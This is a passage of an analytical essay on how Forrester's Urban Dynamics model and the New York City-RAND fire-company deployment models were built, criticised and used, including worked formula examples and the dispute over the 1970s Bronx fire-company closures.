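| The national economy, with cities and suburbs | Job provision could also work |

This comparison is the best evidence that the system boundary affected Forrester's conclusions, but it does not completely isolate the boundary's effect, because the national model was a full revision of his and differed in other ways. Clearance also kept its benefits when every central city did it, presumably because the freed land attracted industry that would not otherwise have existed. The comparison therefore does more to restore the case for training and job programs than to weaken the case for clearance.

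The model's omission of suburbs was a serious problem in itself. Bartelet's *Analysis of the boundaries and a possible extension* quotes Forrester's description of his subject as a suburb or a city's core, "but probably not an area containing both". By the 1960s many employers and better-paid workers were moving from the core to the suburbs. If a factory moves ten miles out and its workers commute to it, they keep their jobs even though the core has lost them.

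### How much the missing data mattered

Aaron Fleisher, who taught planning at MIT, complained that the book cited no data to support the relationships it assumed. In *System Dynamics Approach to Urban Planning*, White, Dajani and Wright (1974) concluded that the model did not represent a city accurately, though they saw great potential in simulating social systems. Douglass Lee's complaint that large models needed too much data hardly applied to Forrester, who used very little.

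Forrester replied that people usually have enough information about a system's structure but cannot work out its consequences. Like Britton Harris, he also argued that officials who don't use a computer model still rely on unstated assumptions. But writing an assumption into a model does not provide evidence for it.

The toy city suggests that judgement is adequate for establishing the direction of the effect but not its size. Building extra housing lowers jobs per worker as long as it attracts anyone at all and creates no jobs. But if people respond to housing only a quarter as strongly as to jobs, the 21 homes attract about four newcomers instead of ten. A city deciding whether the homes are worth building needs to know which figure is closer, and Forrester had not measured how strongly people respond to housing.

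William Patterson, an engineer who was sympathetic to the method, raised a different problem in Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*. Forrester claimed that complex systems tend to resist policy changes and undo outside help. Patterson pointed out that everything in the model was inside a feedback loop, so the model was bound to behave this way. He compared it to a heated building. Opening a window beside the thermostat may make the rest of the building hotter, but turning the thermostat down would cool it. If Forrester had left out the urban equivalent of the thermostat setting, the resistance he found was a property of his model and might not exist in real cities.

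### Values inside the equations

Some of Forrester's assumptions were about people's attitudes to their poorer neighbours. One multiplier made the city less attractive to skilled workers as the underemployed became more numerous. It had no effect when there were two skilled workers for each underemployed person, and reduced the city's attractiveness by 20 per cent when the numbers were equal. This might describe people's behaviour fairly, but treating it as fixed made reducing the number of poor residents a way to improve the city, and excluded policies that might change the behaviour. The model also left out race, although discrimination had a large effect on where people could live and work.

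The choice of success measure also involved values. Jarzynka argued that Forrester had framed the problem as economic stagnation, with too much land used for housing and too many underemployed people relative to skilled workers. A city can improve that ratio by training poor residents or by getting them to leave. A planner concerned about overcrowding or living standards would have judged the same runs differently. Ida Hoos, the critic of California's aerospace studies, objected in a 1972 book that Forrester called policies desirable or undesirable without explaining how he judged them.

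Forrester maintained that the four programmes ranged from ineffective to harmful whichever criteria he used, including their long-run effect on low-income people. That answers the charge that he cared only about business. But he counted only low-income people living in the city, so this criterion, like the others, excluded effects outside it.

### Jarzynka's rebuilt model

System dynamics researchers worked on the objections. The System Dynamics Society's list of the MIT group's memos includes several from 1971 that reply to critics, discuss the values in the model or deal with modelling the suburbs. Outside that group, few people tested the model by changing it. Bartelet found only two papers evaluating it in 35 years of the field's main journal, and considered neither a thorough test.

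Jarzynka's paper is therefore unusually useful. She was a master's student at the University at Albany and a supporter of public housing, and in her full essay she acknowledged her bias against the model. She made two lasting changes to the model. Forrester had counted uninhabitable homes in the supply of low-cost housing, so the stagnant city appeared to have a surplus. Jarzynka moved them into a separate stock, and a housing shortage appeared. She also removed the multiplier for the extra attraction of housing programmes, which could triple arrivals. She pointed out that most cities had such programmes and long waiting lists, and that studies of housing turnover found that the cheapest vacancies usually went to people already living in the city.

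When Forrester lectured to city officials, a man from Harlem told him that the neighborhood certainly did not have too much housing. By Forrester's account, the man later changed his mind and gave him a report on the large amount of empty and abandoned housing in New York. Both men could have been right about the facts, since a city can have thousands of empty buildings and still be short of homes fit to live in.

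Jarzynka then ran several policies in both versions.

| Policy | Forrester's model | Jarzynka's version |
|---|---|---|
| Demolish 5% of the worst housing a year | Fewer underemployed people and lower unemployment among them | Little change |
| Build housing for skilled workers | Less crowding, but more unemployment | Much the same |
| Replace some slums with mixed-income housing | Almost no change | Too much housing, and more unemployment |
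| Give rent vouchers to 2% of the underemployed a year | Almost no change | Almost no change, with no harm to employment |

The demolition result is the most damaging to Forrester's advice, though the two runs tested slightly different policies. Forrester demolished homes whether or not people lived in them, while Jarzynka removed only uninhabitable ones. Forrester's gains may have depended on reducing the supply of usable homes, which is hard to present as a benefit to the people who needed them.

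Jarzynka nevertheless concluded that her changes mostly reinforced the model, since every programme that built housing still worsened employment figures. This result gives the model less independent support than it appears to, because her version still had one city in an unchanging environment, and the toy version shows that adding homes to such a city lowers jobs per worker almost automatically. Vouchers avoided the problem because they helped people rent existing homes.

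Jarzynka also tried to reproduce Detroit, which had built little public housing and cleared land for industry, much as Forrester advised. Businesses did not come, and the city had about 60,000 empty lots. Forrester's standard run could not produce this, because businesses in it built wherever land was available. Jarzynka increased skilled workers' aversion to living near the underemployed, so that equal numbers of the two groups cut the city's attractiveness to skilled workers by 50 per cent instead of 20. She gave managers the same aversion. The simulated city then lost people and had plenty of empty land.

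She saw this as a sign of the model's robustness. It can also be read as a warning, because a fairly small change to an unmeasured curve turned a city that was short of land into one with land to spare, and clearing more land is useful only where land is short. Changing the curve also did not show that class prejudice caused Detroit's decline, since car companies had moved to places with cheaper labour.

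### Lowell and the later applications

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave MIT $210,000 to validate the model, and the researchers began applying it in Lowell, an old Massachusetts mill city with 12 per cent unemployment. *Urban dynamics: The first fifty years* is an insider's history by Louis Alfeld, who directed this work from 1970 to 1975. HUD insisted that the advisory committee include some of the model's harshest critics. The committee wanted published evidence for each relationship in the model, while the researchers wanted the members to suggest alternatives they could test. HUD replied, correctly, that the members' failure to correct a weak hypothesis was not evidence for it, but the argument left both sides with nothing to test.

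Lowell's politicians were more receptive. The researchers told them that land for employers was scarce, and the city refused to rezone an industrial site for a new high school. The school board had been using an empty factory there and turned down a chance to buy it cheaply, saying the city needed the building for jobs. Six months later Wang, a computer company, bought it and brought 1,000 jobs. The city also enforced its building code more strictly and encouraged existing firms to expand.

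This is the clearest case of Forrester's ideas affecting a decision. The decision seems to have been a good one, but that does not validate the model. A city with 12 per cent unemployment might have saved a factory for employers without the model, and Alfeld admitted that nobody could separate its effect from other influences, although he was sure it had helped. The researchers had adjusted the model to match Lowell's past growth but had almost no records of the city's housing and jobs to check it against. HUD was not convinced and ended its support.

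Alfeld's later projects had different clients. In Boston, a $50,000 foundation grant paid for a review of the city's ten-year plan, but the researchers' criticism had little effect. In Marlborough, Massachusetts, where Alfeld became planning director, he used the theory to design a programme of house repairs, parking and land purchases without mentioning the model. In Florida, a developer used simulations to argue that its new town of Palm Coast should not have to build all its affordable housing at the start, because older homes would become cheap as they aged. The developer wanted the model partly to persuade state officials, which comes close to using it as justification, but planners there also used it to resist a sales department that wanted to sell mainly to retirees.

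The suburb of Concord shows the boundary problem in a real town. Residents who wanted to stop growth built small models with Alfeld and concluded that limiting housing was the surest way. The town bought land that developers could have used and restricted its utility lines. Its population rose only from 15,000 in 1970 to 16,500 in 1990, while a house that had cost $42,500 rose in value to more than $300,000. Consumer prices roughly tripled over those years, so the real price about doubled. Alfeld considered this a success and remarked that only newcomers had paid for it. It was a success by the residents' measure, but that measure left out the costs to families who could no longer afford Concord and had to look for homes elsewhere.

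### What reached Washington

Forrester had readers in the federal government. In February 1969 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, President Nixon's adviser on urban affairs, told Forrester in a letter that he had done "something exceedingly important" and invited him to speak to the White House staff. Wood reports that Moynihan circulated *Urban Dynamics* there and praised Forrester's research in a speech that October. Forrester testified to a House subcommittee the following year. According to Wood, he also influenced the sociologist Nathan Glazer, whose 1971 essay on the limits of social policy was part of a wider turn against federal programmes.

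There is little other evidence that the model influenced federal policy. In January 1973 the Nixon administration froze new commitments for subsidised housing, which is roughly what a reader of Forrester might have recommended. But officials had other reasons for the freeze, including the programmes' cost and scandals in some of them, and no known memo or decision links it to the model. HUD, which examined the model most closely, rejected it, so there is little basis for saying that federal housing officials trusted it too much.

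The administration was already looking for arguments against its predecessor's social programmes, and Wood thinks Moynihan was interested in Forrester's conclusions, not in how he had reached them. If so, a version of the model that included suburbs, and in which job programmes worked, would probably have lost Forrester some readers in the White House without saving any of the programmes.

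## How New York's fire-company models worked

New York's fire models had a much clearer effect on decisions than Forrester's did. In 1972 the Fire Department closed some fire companies and moved others, relying mainly on a formula simple enough to work out on a desk calculator. The formula came from the New York City-RAND Institute, which spent almost eight years studying where to put the city's fire companies and when to send them out.

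### The institute and its Fire Project

Frederick Hayes, Mayor Lindsay's first budget director, wanted a research organisation to study the city's problems. He asked the Ford Foundation to pay for one, and when that failed he went to RAND. The first contracts covered fire, police, housing and health services. Green and Kolesar recall that Lindsay hired RAND without consulting the agencies, so some officials thought the researchers were City Hall spies. The Fire Department was friendlier, because its chief thought the researchers could help advance his own plans.

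The Fire Project ran from January 1968 until the institute closed in September 1975. Fire alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while firefighting resources had barely grown. Some companies answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, or nearly one an hour. Higher wages were already raising the department's costs by over 20 per cent a year, so adding enough companies to keep up would have been very expensive.

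The department first wanted a better communications system. Swersey (1971), in *Applications of Systems Analysis to Urban Fire Protection*, describes what the team found in Brooklyn's dispatching office, where one person made the decisions for the whole borough. The average delay before a company set out rose slowly until the office was handling about 25 alarms an hour, then climbed steeply, passing three minutes at 30 an hour. Busy periods in Brooklyn were already close to that point. The department tried splitting the borough between two decision-makers, and in one test the office handled 43 alarms in an hour, more than it ever had before.

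That delay is part of response time, the time between a call and the arrival of a crew. The team's best-known formulas predicted only travel time, and the policies the team compared often differed by a few seconds.

### Simulating the Bronx

The researchers went to fires, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning five years of punch-card records that nobody had analysed. They then built a simulation of firefighting in the Bronx, which Carter and Ignall (1970) described in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*.

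The program generated random alarms, basing their locations and numbers on past records. It gave each alarm a type, which determined how many engine companies (which pump water) and ladder companies (which force entry and carry out rescues) were needed, and for how long. The program then applied a dispatching rule, calculated when each company would arrive, and counted it as busy until the incident was over. By running the same alarms under different rules, the team could compare response times and workloads without experimenting on real fires.

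The simulation was soon useful in labour negotiations. When someone pulled a street alarm, dispatchers traditionally sent the three closest engines and two closest ladders, or as many of those as were free. The unions wanted more companies to share the work. Managers wanted to send just two engines and one ladder, which the unions said would slow the response.

Both sides were partly wrong. Adding companies reduced workloads less than expected, because more companies were free to go to each alarm. Sending fewer companies to each alarm got the first two engines and the first ladder there sooner, but delayed the third engine and second ladder. The team then tested sending fewer companies while adding a few extra companies during the busy night hours. Every company arrived sooner, including the third engine and second ladder, even though dispatchers sent those two only if the first crew to arrive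 asked for them. This was possible because a third engine that wasn't sent to a false alarm was free to go to the next real fire. The department adopted this plan.

The simulation's main drawback was the effort it required. Walker, who led the project in its last years, estimated that another city would need at least a year and about two person-years of work to use it properly.

### The square-root law

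Peter Kolesar, a Columbia University researcher on the team, had spent days surrounded by maps of firehouses and fires. He asked Edward Blum, then the project's leader, why there was no simple general law for how many companies a city needed. Blum answered that response distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of companies.

The reason is geometric. If *n* companies share an area *A*, each covers a patch of *A*/*n*, and the width of a patch is proportional to the square root of its size. For a square patch with its firehouse in the middle and streets on a grid, the average trip is half the patch's width. Walker (1975), in *The Deployment of Emergency Services*, gives the working version:

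D = k √(A / (n − b))

Here *D* is the average distance the closest available company travels, *b* is the average number of companies busy elsewhere, and *k* depends on the streets and where the firehouses are. Walker put *k* at about 0.55 for fire companies in several cities, close to the 0.5 of the idealised grid. In an area of 4 square miles with 16 companies, all free, the average distance would be 0.55 × √(4/16), or about 0.28 miles.

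### From distance to minutes

The department did not know how fast its engines travelled, so in the summer of 1971 fifteen companies carried stopwatches on more than 2,000 responses. The firefighters' union resisted at first, and some watches were thrown against firehouse walls.

*Determining the Relation between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* explains the results with simple physics. On a short trip, an engine speeds up for half the distance and slows down for the other half, so the time depends on the square root of the distance. On a longer trip it reaches a steady speed, and each extra mile adds the same amount of time. Walker's average figures, in minutes and miles, were

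T = 2.10 √D for trips up to 0.38 miles

T = 0.65 + 1.70 D for longer trips

The 1.70 minutes a mile implies a cruising speed of about 35 miles an hour. Traffic and time of day had only minor effects on average speeds, which is surprising for New York. Only 15 of the city's roughly 375 companies took part, and only in summer, so the experiment is better evidence for the general shape of the curve than for the speed in any one neighbourhood.

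Kolesar combined distance and speed in one formula, which he published in *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times*:

ET = α + β [A / (n − λES)]^γ

*ET* is the expected, or average, travel time in a region. *A* is the region's area, *n* is the number of companies stationed there and *λ* is the number of alarms an hour. *ES* is the average time companies spend on an alarm, added up across all the companies that work at it. So *λES* is the average number of companies busy. Ten alarms an hour, each taking 0.8 company-hours, would keep eight companies busy on average.

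Kolesar estimated the other three numbers for New York. *α* is the part of travel time that does not depend on the spacing between companies, *β* converts that spacing into minutes, and *γ* sets how quickly travel time rises as companies become scarcer. If every trip were long enough for the engine to reach cruising speed, *γ* would be ½, and Walker's figures would make *α* 0.65 and *β* about 0.94. If every trip were short, *γ* would be nearer ¼. Extra companies therefore reduce travel time by a smaller proportion than they reduce distance. In a 4-square-mile area, going from 4 companies to 16 halves the average distance but cuts travel time by only about 30 per cent, from 1.6 minutes to 1.1.

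### The firehouse-siting model

Kolesar's formula could estimate the effect of removing a company from a region, but it could not identify which one to remove. The firehouse-siting model worked with individual alarm boxes. A planner entered the map coordinates of every box and firehouse, and the program estimated the distances between them, typically by adding 15 per cent to the straight-line distance. It then converted the distances to travel times and compared the existing firehouses with a proposed arrangement.

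The model gave results for the whole city, for each region and for the area where travel times would change. The choice of area made a large difference in a later study of New Haven, Connecticut. Swersey, Goldring and Geyer (1993), in *Improving Fire Department Productivity*, used the model to calculate that closing one engine company would add less than five seconds to the average travel time across the city, but about 45 seconds in the area that company served.

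The model's main weakness was that it calculated *static* response times, treating every company as if it were always in its firehouse. Suppose company A is 0.3 miles from an alarm box, B is 0.9 miles away and C is 1.5. By Walker's figures, their trips take 1.15, 2.18 and 3.20 minutes. In the siting model, A always answers, so closing it means B answers instead and the response takes 1.03 minutes longer.

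Suppose A and B are each out 30 per cent of the time, independently of each other, and C is always free. The average before any closure is then 1.55 minutes. If A closes and B takes over its work, B may be out 60 per cent of the time, and the average rises to 2.79 minutes. The closure adds 1.24 minutes, a fifth more than in the static calculation.

Walker's guide said the static assumption was reasonable if an average company was available at least 90 per cent of the time. New Haven easily met this standard, since its busiest company was out 4.5 per cent of the time. New York's busiest companies did not, since a company that answered 8,000 alarms a year and spent 20 minutes on each would be out 30 per cent of the time. The institute's simulation could account for busy companies. In Denver, the institute used it to check that a plan to go from 44 companies to 39 would still work when many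 were busy.

### Rider's parameter and the choice of who loses a company

Kenneth Rider, another Columbia researcher, built a model that divided a fixed number of companies among regions. The user chose the objective by setting a parameter. At 0, the model equalised average travel times across regions; at 1, it minimised the average travel time to all incidents in the city; and at very large values, it equalised the companies' workloads. An intermediate value gave results close to the allocations several cities already had.

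Two made-up districts, each covering 4 square miles, show how much depends on this number. The crowded district has 16 companies and ten times as many fires as the quiet one, which has 4 companies. For simplicity, *k* is 1 and no companies are busy.

| | Crowded district | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance now | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| After closing one company | 0.516 | 1.155 |
| Increase | 3% | 15% |
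| Number of fires | 10 | 1 |
| Total added distance | 0.164 | 0.155 |

An official who wants equal response times will close a company in the crowded district, where distances are shorter and would barely rise. One who wants the shortest total distance will narrowly favor closing one in the quiet district. With *k* at its realistic value of 0.55, a closure would add about one second to the average trip in the crowded district or nine seconds in the quiet one.

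The choice between the districts is no longer close once busy companies are counted. If 8 of the crowded district's 16 companies are usually out, closing one raises the average distance from 0.707 to 0.756, roughly three times the increase if all 16 were available. With a tenth of the fires, the quiet district would have an average of 0.8 companies busy, and closing one there would add 0.230 per fire. Across all fires, the added distance would be 0.49 in the crowded district and 0.23 in the quiet one. Equalising response times would still mean closing the company in the crowded district.

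Given a free hand with all 20 companies, and again ignoring busy ones, the three aims lead to very different allocations.

| Aim | Companies (crowded, quiet) | Average distance (crowded, quiet) | Average for all fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal distances | 10 and 10 | 0.63 and 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Shortest average | 16 and 4 | 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Roughly equal workloads | 18 and 2 | 0.47 and 1.41 | 0.56 |

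Rider's model made this choice explicit and left it to the department, which is better than hiding it in the equations. But "equal" here refers only to travel time. If the two districts have the same number of residents, a person in the crowded one is ten times as likely to have a fire, and so faces much greater risk even when fire companies reach both districts equally fast. The department used the model in December 1974 and June 1975, when it had to choose which regions would lose companies.

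### How much does a mile matter?

The department's main objective was to minimise loss of life and property, but the formulas predicted distance and travel time as proxies. Two of the modellers, Carter and Ignall, discussed the use of proxies in their 1970 report, along with the difficulty of handling deaths, which were too rare for a simulation to treat like ordinary alarms. More than twenty years later, Swersey and colleagues wrote that attempts to work out what a minute of response time was worth had still not produced valid general results.

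The institute's researchers tried to measure how fire severity varied with response distance. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) used records of 115,000 building fires in New York from 1968 to 1970 and counted a fire as serious if it destroyed more than 15 per cent of the building's contents. An estimated 3 to 7 per cent of fires were already serious when the first company set out. In wood-frame and other non-fireproof buildings, the share of fires that were serious on arrival typically rose by about 5 per cent for each extra mile the company travelled.

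That could mean 5 per cent of the original fraction or 5 percentage points. If 50 fires in 1,000 are serious at dispatch, an extra mile produces 2.5 more serious fires on the first reading and 50 more on the second. The first is probably right, because RAND also reported that the fraction was 10 per cent smaller for telephone alarms, and a fraction of 7 per cent or less cannot fall by 10 percentage points. On that reading, the closure in the quiet district, which adds 0.085 miles when *k* is 0.55, would produce about one more serious fire for every 5,000 fires.

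The study's result supports the modellers' view that closing one company in a well-covered area did little harm. But it measured property damage, so it does not show how many deaths a longer trip causes. It also came out five years after the 1972 closures, so the department had decided on them using a proxy whose link to losses was still largely a matter of judgement.

For planning purposes, the team used another definition of a serious fire, which required an occupied building and two ladder companies at work. This left out fires in vacant buildings, which can spread to occupied buildings next door.

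The models also left out the possibility that slower arrivals would make fires take more work, leaving fewer companies free. In the simulation, a late arrival did not make a fire last longer, and Kolesar's formula treats *ES* as fixed. Suppose that in the crowded district, with 8 companies busy, slower arrivals after a closure made each fire take 5 per cent more work. Then 8.4 companies would be busy and 6.6 free, instead of 7, and the added distance would be nearly 50 per cent larger. RAND's estimate suggests that a single closure, which would add only about 0.03 miles there, would not have an effect of this size, but the estimate is weaker evidence about many closures in the same area.

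### Testing one model against another

The square-root law assumes an endless region with evenly or randomly placed firehouses and uniformly distributed fires, so the team had to check whether the law held in a real borough. A direct test would have required the department to vary the number of companies in a district and see what happened. Ignall, Kolesar and Walker (1978), in *Using Simulation to Develop and Validate Analytic Models*, called this "unthinkable" and used the Bronx simulation instead.

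They made seven runs of about 3,500 alarms each, with 5 to 30 alarms an hour and 12 to 31 ladder companies. If the law is right, distance should vary with the number of free companies raised to the power −0.5. In a typical run, the best-fitting exponent was −0.501 when they used the number free at the moment of each alarm, and −0.622 when they used long-run averages, which matter more for deciding how many companies to keep.

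The difference arises because the number of free companies fluctuates. If 2 companies are free half the time and 6 the other half, the average is 4, which gives a distance of 1 mile in the 4-square-mile example with *k* at 1. The true average is about 1.11 miles, because having only 2 companies free lengthens trips more than having 6 free shortens them. Ignall and colleagues considered the fit close enough, and the two curves nearly coincided over the range they tested. But the fitted exponent implies that going from 4 available companies to 3 adds 20 per cent to the average distance, compared with 15 per cent under the simple law. The simple law may therefore have understated the harm of closing a company in thinly covered areas.

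Another shortcut estimated the chance that the closest two ladder companies were both free as *a*², where *a* is the fraction of the time that ladder companies are available. The estimate was less accurate where companies were busiest. In most of the test runs for the north Bronx, it was within a percentage point of the simulation, but in the south Bronx it was always too high, by 5 to 12 points. One likely reason is that neighbouring companies tend to be busy together, since they are all sent to a big fire.

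Critics charged that the institute had checked its models only against another model, which is true of these tests. The runs showed that the formulas agreed with the simulation, but they didn't test whether the simulation matched what happened in New York. Ignall and colleagues said in a footnote that they were skipping that question and assuming the simulation was valid. The only test they mentioned was for "face" validity, meaning that the simulation's behaviour looked reasonable to people who knew the system.

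The charge does not apply to all of the institute's work. Kolesar and Blum (1973) confirmed the law with real measurements in *Square Root Laws for Fire Engine Response Distances*, and the travel-time curve came from the stopwatch experiment. When Swersey and colleagues compared the siting model with 50 actual fires in New Haven, its average travel time was close to the real one. The distance and travel-time estimates therefore had reasonable support, but there was much less evidence on how a borough with a heavy workload would perform after losing companies.

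Rodrick and Deborah Wallace were the models' most persistent critics. Their paper *Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980), published in the field's own journal, disputed an article by Jan Chaiken of RAND that described the models' use as a success. Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980) that the Wallaces were repeating allegations about New York between 1972 and 1976 that they had been making for more than three years, and that Chaiken's article barely mentioned the city. The point about the article was fair, but it had no bearing on whether the models had worked in New York.

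### The changes of 1972

By 1972 the number of alarms had fallen slightly and the city was short of money. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues, 1975), which had a Fire Department co-author, describes the changes made in November 1972. The department disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven. In areas with many fires, it also introduced "adaptive response", initially sending fewer companies to alarms that past records suggested were less likely to be serious.

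According to Walker, the square-root law was the main model behind the closures and moves. It was a better choice than a static calculation because it accounts for companies being busy. But it cannot distinguish one firehouse from another, so decisions about which companies to close or move must have depended partly on maps, local knowledge and judgement.

Adaptive response was more beneficial than the closures. *An Algorithm for the Initial Dispatch of Fire Companies* describes a more refined version, which the researchers simulated using real incidents from July 1972. In the simulation, the second engine and second ladder reached serious fires 25 to 45 seconds sooner on average, and the total workload hardly changed.

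In an application for a prize, the team put the savings at more than $5 million a year, on an operating budget of $375 million. Disbanding six fire companies must have accounted for at least $3 million of that, since each company cost more than the project's own budget of about $500,000 a year. The estimate covered only the department's spending. A full account would also have subtracted any extra fire losses, which nobody had estimated.

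The team also reported lighter workloads and "a more equitable distribution of fire companies throughout the City". If "equitable" meant more equal travel times, pursuing that goal would mean moving companies out of the crowded district in the example.

Other researchers admired the work. The team's application won second prize in a 1974 competition for management science in practice. A method for temporarily moving companies into firehouses left empty by a big fire won the Lanchester Prize in 1975. A journal had earlier rejected the paper on this method because a referee complained that it had "not a single lemma or theorem". A NATO prize for systems science followed in 1976.

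One of the team's most sensible proposals was to match staffing more closely to demand. The city kept the same number of companies on duty around the clock, although both real fires and false alarms peaked in the evening. The researchers devised several ways to change this, but the firefighters' union defeated every one. By 1974 the mayor's office was asking for more company closures.

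## The fire-company closures and the dispute over what burned the Bronx

New York kept closing fire companies after 1972 while fire and abandonment emptied large parts of the Bronx. The borough lost nearly 303,000 residents between 1970 and 1980, and 38 of its 340 census tracts lost at least half their homes. Critics blame RAND's models for the closures and the closures for the fires, two claims that need separate evidence.

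The census figures come from Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe's *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, a rebuttal of Flood's 2010 book *The Fires*. She is the daughter of John O'Hagan, who became fire chief in 1964 and fire commissioner in 1973, according to her own account and the Appellate Division, First Department's biography, *Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe*. She has a personal stake in the dispute, but she draws heavily on annual reports, court papers and other records that her opponents can check.

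### Four rounds of cuts

| Date | Companies closed | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| November 1972 | 6 | 7 companies moved |
| December 1974 | 8 | Several support units closed |
| July 1975 | 21 | All reopened within about two and a half weeks |
| November 1975 | 7 | |

Not counting the temporary closures of July 1975, the city closed 21 fire companies, nearly 6 per cent of the 375 it had before the first cuts.

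It also reduced crew sizes. Thomson (2012) reports in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering* that engine crews fell from five firefighters to four in 1975 and ladder crews from six to five. If every company lost one person, this took about 375 firefighters off each shift, compared with little more than 100 from closing 21 companies. The true figure was probably lower than 375, because O'Hagan Wolfe says that by late 1974 only 32 companies, all in poor neighbourhoods, still had crews of six. If she is right, the cut in ladder crews fell mainly on those neighbourhoods.

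RAND's formulas counted fire companies but not the number of firefighters in each. An engine with four firefighters arrived as quickly as one with five, so the formulas would have shown no loss from reducing crew sizes, which may have been the largest cut.

### Why the counts disagree

According to Thomson, Deborah and Rodrick Wallace say that 35 fire companies were cut between 1972 and 1975. The closures of 1972, 1974 and July 1975 also add up to 35, but this may be a coincidence, since the Wallaces may instead have counted companies that moved or special units such as squads.

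Green and Kolesar report that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies. Closing a location did not always mean disbanding its company, which explains much of the gap. The figure of 10 is still hard to reconcile with the 14 companies disbanded in 1972 and 1974 alone, though the department may have re-formed some of them later.

O'Hagan Wolfe counts 28 companies disbanded and 23 opened from 1965 to 1977, a net loss of only five. (Her figures for the separate boroughs add up to 21 openings, which would make the loss seven.) Her count includes reorganisations. For example, the second company at Engine 46's firehouse disbanded in 1969 to form a company at Engine 88's. That company disbanded in 1972 to form Engine 72. These changes add two disbandments and two openings to her totals, although the number of companies stayed the same.

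Her starting date also makes the cuts look smaller. The city added ten companies in 1967 and 1968 alone, so a count that begins in 1965 subtracts those additions from the later closures. A measure of what happened to fire protection after 1972 should start from the level just before the cuts. She says elsewhere that the fiscal crisis reduced the number of fire companies by 7 per cent, which would be about 26 of the original 375. That is close to Green and Kolesar's 24 locations and not far from the 21 closures in the table.

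The borough figures weaken the claim that closures alone caused the Bronx's losses. From 1965 to 1977 the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five, while Manhattan gained two and lost nine. In the main rounds of cuts, the Bronx permanently lost three companies in 1974 and none in November 1975. But it had far more alarms than in 1965, so its protection could have worsened even with more companies. The count of 28 leaves out 45 special units that the city disbanded and 25 that it opened, some of which fought fires in the busiest areas.

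### Who chose the companies

The mayor's office decided how much to save, and the Fire Department chose which companies to close. In 1974 Mayor Abraham Beame announced that twelve would close. According to O'Hagan Wolfe, her father persuaded him to close only eight by giving up two small fireboats and several support units. She maintains that RAND was "not in the room" when officials made these decisions. Green and Kolesar describe a larger role for the models. They say the department used them to find the closures likely to do the least harm, but that other considerations, "some overtly political", also mattered.

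O'Hagan described the 1974 method in a sworn statement, which the federal court quoted in *Towns v. Beame* (1974). Staff divided the city into 21 regions and sorted them into seven types by fire hazard and alarm pattern. They used a RAND model to find areas with unusually short response times for their type. Within those areas, they chose which companies to close after calculating how closures would affect distance, response time and workload.

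Comparing similar areas with each other was sensible, since it stopped the department from treating the South Bronx as overprotected merely because engines took longer to cross Staten Island. But Thomson points out that cities put extra companies where fires are common, which shortens response times there. If a city then uses response times to choose cuts when money runs out, those same neighbourhoods look like the best places to cut. Of the 26 companies that New York closed in 2003 or proposed to close in 2011, Thomson found 21 in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

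The danger was greatest with "second sections", extra companies that shared a firehouse with an overworked one. The department created 12 of these between 1967 and 1970 and disbanded or moved ten of them in 1972 and 1974. Closing one doesn't change the distance to the nearest firehouse, because another company remains at the same address. But if each company is out 30 per cent of the time, as in the siting-model example, a closure could leave the firehouse empty 60 per cent of the time instead of 9 per cent.

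To account for this problem, the department weighted response distances by how often the nearest companies were available, according to testimony that O'Hagan Wolfe cites. The correction was only as accurate as the estimate of availability, and RAND had found in its own tests that one of its shortcuts was too optimistic in the south Bronx.

The influence of neighbourhood politics is harder to trace. According to O'Hagan Wolfe, Flood claimed that politically powerful districts got their companies back after July 1975 and poor ones did not, and that O'Hagan "fudged" data to protect the powerful. She replies that all 21 companies reopened, in places ranging from the Upper East Side to poor parts of Brooklyn. She also found a company in Queens that closed on schedule in 1972 despite an assemblyman's objection. These examples weaken Flood's claim about July 1975, but they do not rule out political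 influence on the permanent closures. Green and Kolesar acknowledged that influence and had no reason to exaggerate it.

### The models in court

Opponents of the closures went to federal court in 1972 and 1974, arguing that the cuts discriminated against minority neighbourhoods. According to the city's figures in *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), the redeployment would cut the engines serving Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant from 72 to 67, a loss of 7 per cent, while the city as a whole was disbanding under 2 per cent of its 377 units.

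The judge refused to halt the plan but said the plaintiffs had raised a "substantial question on the merits". His opinion did not name RAND. He relied on the fire commissioner's sworn statement that a late injunction would "wreak havoc", and on the plaintiffs' lack of strong evidence about what these particular changes would do.

RAND's work was much more important in *Towns*. The plaintiffs' witnesses said that minority residents made up 90 to 99 per cent of the population in seven of the eight areas losing companies. The judge doubted that the number was above five but assumed seven for the sake of argument. The city then had to show that a racially neutral method had produced this result. It offered O'Hagan's statement, testimony from one of his chiefs and several RAND reports. The judge concluded that officials had relied solely on "neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data"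 and called the location of the closures "a fortuitous circumstance".

The court hearing took two days. The judge received census material at two o'clock on the second afternoon and ruled that day because the companies were due to close the next morning. He said it was not his job to judge the wisdom of the cuts, and he did not test whether the models predicted response times accurately or ask whether more equal response times were the right aim. Choosing that aim made closures more likely where many companies were close together. In New York those areas were often poor and had many fires, so a formula could have a predictable racial effect even if it left out race.

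Green and Kolesar say that the strength of the analysis helped defeat the lawsuits, and the ruling in *Towns* supports them. The judge also found that the city had done the analysis before choosing the companies, so the city did not simply use a model to defend a decision it had already made. But neither ruling settled whether the closures were discriminatory. The judges had only denied requests to block the closures temporarily, and according to O'Hagan Wolfe, the plaintiffs let both cases lapse and formally ended them in 1974 and 1976.

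### The case that the cuts spread the fires

The Wallaces argue that fire in poor neighbourhoods behaved like a contagious disease. In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, a 2017 online extract from their 1998 book, they write that the RAND-recommended cuts "triggered an epidemic of building fires" and worsened a related epidemic of abandonment. When fire badly damages a building, the tenants have to leave, the owner stops paying for repairs, and the empty shell is more likely to burn again and damage the buildings around it.

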